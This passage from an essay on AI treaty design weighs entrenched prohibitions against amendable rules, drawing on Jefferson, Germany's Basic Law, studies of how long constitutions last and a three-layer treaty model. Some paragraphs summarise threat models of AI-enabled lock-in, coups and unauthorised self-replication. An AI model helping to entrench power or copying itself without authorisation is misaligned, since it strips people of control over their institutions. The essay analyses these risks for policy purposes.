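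The countries that lead in AI will have similar power over the first AI treaties. One test for this problem is whether a government would accept the rule without knowing if it would be ahead or behind in AI. A ban on AI control of nuclear launch would probably pass this test. A permanent rule that only today's leaders may train the largest models would fail it, even if the governments that wrote it sincerely believed it made the world safer.

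Thomas Jefferson objected to binding later generations at all. In a 1789 letter to James Madison, he calculated from mortality tables that half of all living adults would be dead in about 19 years, and concluded that every constitution and law should expire after that long. He didn't think a right of repeal was enough, because factions and corrupt legislators could obstruct it. Madison replied that regular expiry would cause dangerous gaps between governments, and that the living inherit benefits as well as burdens from the dead.

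Jefferson's principle gives only limited support to abolishing AI prohibitions, because a generation that permits an irreversible catastrophe takes more choices away from its successors than any law could. The principle is a much stronger argument against entrenching licensing rules or a particular country's voting share, where later people would lose control and gain little protection.

Article 79(3) of Germany's 1949 Basic Law forbids amendments that would affect human dignity, democracy and certain other basic principles. Two-thirds majorities in both chambers can change almost everything else, and have done so more than 60 times.

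*The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), by Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton, is the main statistical study of how long constitutions last. The researchers put a constitution's life expectancy at about 19 years, the same as Jefferson's figure. Constitutions that were easier to amend tended to last longer, apparently because politicians who could not adapt a constitution were more likely to replace it. Treaties face the same risk if members cannot update them.

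The finding does not settle how hard amendment should be. Ginsburg and Melton reported in 2015 that a country's amendment habits explained how often it changed its constitution better than its formal rules did. Stable politics may also make a constitution both easier to amend and more likely to last. The research supports making most of an AI treaty amendable, but it offers little evidence on whether a short permanent core, like the one in Germany's constitution, would shorten the treaty's life.

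### Rules that might never end

Nineteen years may be a poor guide to how long institutions will last once AI systems run them. In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that advanced AI could keep an institution pursuing the same goals for millions of years or more. Their argument has three parts:

1. Digital storage with error correction could preserve a detailed record of the founders' goals almost indefinitely.
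2. AI systems built to share those goals could interpret and carry them out, and later copies could replace any that had drifted.
3. If the institution had overwhelming economic and military power, no outsider could overthrow it.

Small changes in the yearly risk of collapse can greatly change how long an institution is likely to last. An institution with a 1% chance of collapsing each year has a 37% chance of surviving a century. If AI reduced that yearly risk to one in 100,000, the institution would have a 90% chance of surviving 10,000 years.

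The conclusion depends on AI systems with stable goals and on one institution or alliance dominating the world, and neither exists. An ordinary treaty clause that forbids amendment would therefore not last nearly that long. The danger increases if governments combine such clauses with chips that enforce rules and AI agents that interpret them, because people would have fewer ways to refuse to carry out a bad rule.

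MacAskill develops the moral side of this worry in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). Past societies were confident that slavery and the subordination of women were acceptable, and he thinks ours is unlikely to have got everything right. He wants people to keep their options open and avoid fixing one set of values too early.

But if every limit on power were easy to repeal, the strongest actor could remove the limits and then entrench its own rules. Tom Davidson, Finnveden and Rose Hadshar warn in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that a leader with advanced AI would need fewer soldiers and officials, who have often stopped coups by refusing to cooperate. MacAskill accepts that the world may have to lock in some institutions to prevent a worse lock-in.

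Both worries support entrenching prohibitions that keep later choices available and leaving positive goals to ordinary politics. A ban on using AI to cancel elections lets future voters choose almost anything, whereas an entrenched duty to maximise economic growth, or to follow one moral theory, would take that choice away from them. A ban on superintelligence falls in between. It denies people whatever benefits superintelligence would bring, but later generations can still choose it as long as some procedure for lifting the ban remains.

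### A treaty in three layers

The tests suggest dividing a treaty according to how quickly its parts go out of date:

| Layer | What it contains | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | The purpose and a few prohibitions | All the parties together, or nobody |
| Slow | Voting rules, inspections and the powers of the technical body | A large majority that includes the leading AI powers |
| Quick | Compute thresholds, tests and lists of techniques | The technical body, within weeks and within set limits |

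The Chemical Weapons Convention already works somewhat like this. It treats any toxic chemical as a weapon unless the owner has it for a permitted purpose, in a type and quantity that fit that purpose. Its lists of chemicals mainly determine what states must declare and what inspectors check. The Salisbury attack was therefore unlawful even though the parties had not yet listed Novichok agents.

An AI treaty could likewise prohibit developing any system that its operators cannot reliably shut down, and use the compute threshold only to decide which projects need inspection. A developer that built such a system below the threshold would still violate the treaty. The parties could then revise the threshold without renegotiating the prohibition.

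The quick layer also needs limits, or the technical body could raise the threshold until nothing was left to inspect. One limit would be the earlier idea of letting the body change the threshold only to offset measured gains in efficiency. The slow layer may matter most in practice because it determines who sits on the technical body and who resolves disputes. A government that wanted to weaken the treaty might find it easier to replace those officials than to attack a popular prohibition.

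### Who decides what the words mean

What a rule prohibits can change even when its text stays the same. Article 9 of Japan's constitution, unchanged since 1947, renounces war and the maintenance of armed forces. Japan nonetheless created its Self-Defense Forces in 1954, and in 2014 the cabinet reinterpreted the article to let the country help defend an ally under attack.

Each of the four prohibitions in the table of candidates has a word that a government could read narrowly:

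| Prohibition | Word in dispute | Narrow reading |
|---|---|---|
| AI control of nuclear launch | Control | An officer has one minute to confirm the AI's recommendation |
| Help with biological weapons | Help | Only instructions that appear in no textbook count |
| Weapons without human control | Human control | One operator approves 600 targets an hour |
| Self-replication without authorisation | Authorisation | One approval covers every later copy |

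At 600 targets an hour, the operator would have six seconds for each. The December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS defines a weapon as autonomous if it can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. The draft sensibly adds that setting the target's parameters beforehand doesn't take a weapon outside the definition. But a government could argue that a six-second approval counts as intervention, which would exempt the weapon.

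Governments already disagree about who should interpret these terms. According to the United Nations transcript of the preparatory meeting in September, Russia agreed that human control was important but wanted states to decide its "specific forms and methods". Austria warned at the same meeting that many different national interpretations could undermine the law. According to another United Nations transcript, Türkiye put on record that nothing in a final report affected states' ability to pursue legitimate research, development and industrial activities. If the Russian position prevailed, states could adopt a permanent ban and each decide what the ban prohibited.

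An independent court would help, though judges can also narrow a permanent rule. In 1970 Germany's Constitutional Court upheld an amendment that allowed secret surveillance without telling the people concerned or letting them go to court. The majority read Article 79(3) as stopping parliament from abandoning the basic principles but letting it modify how they applied. Three of the eight judges dissented.

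Precise definitions, such as the 20/200 standard for blindness, leave less to interpret, but they also show governments exactly what they may still do. For AI, it would be better to write examples into the fixed layer. The treaty could state that approving a target in six seconds never counts as human control, and that a general approval given before a system is built never authorises it to copy itself. Later interpreters could add examples by majority vote but would need consensus to remove one.

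The examples would cover only the cases the drafters thought of. A government could design a weapon that gave its operator seven seconds, or a system that asked for approval in a form nobody would read. The parties could reduce this drift by having AI systems apply the founders' understanding to every new case. Finnveden and his co-authors think this is part of how an institution could last for millions of years. But it would also preserve any mistakes the founders made, so human judges who sometimes misread a prohibition may be the safer choice.
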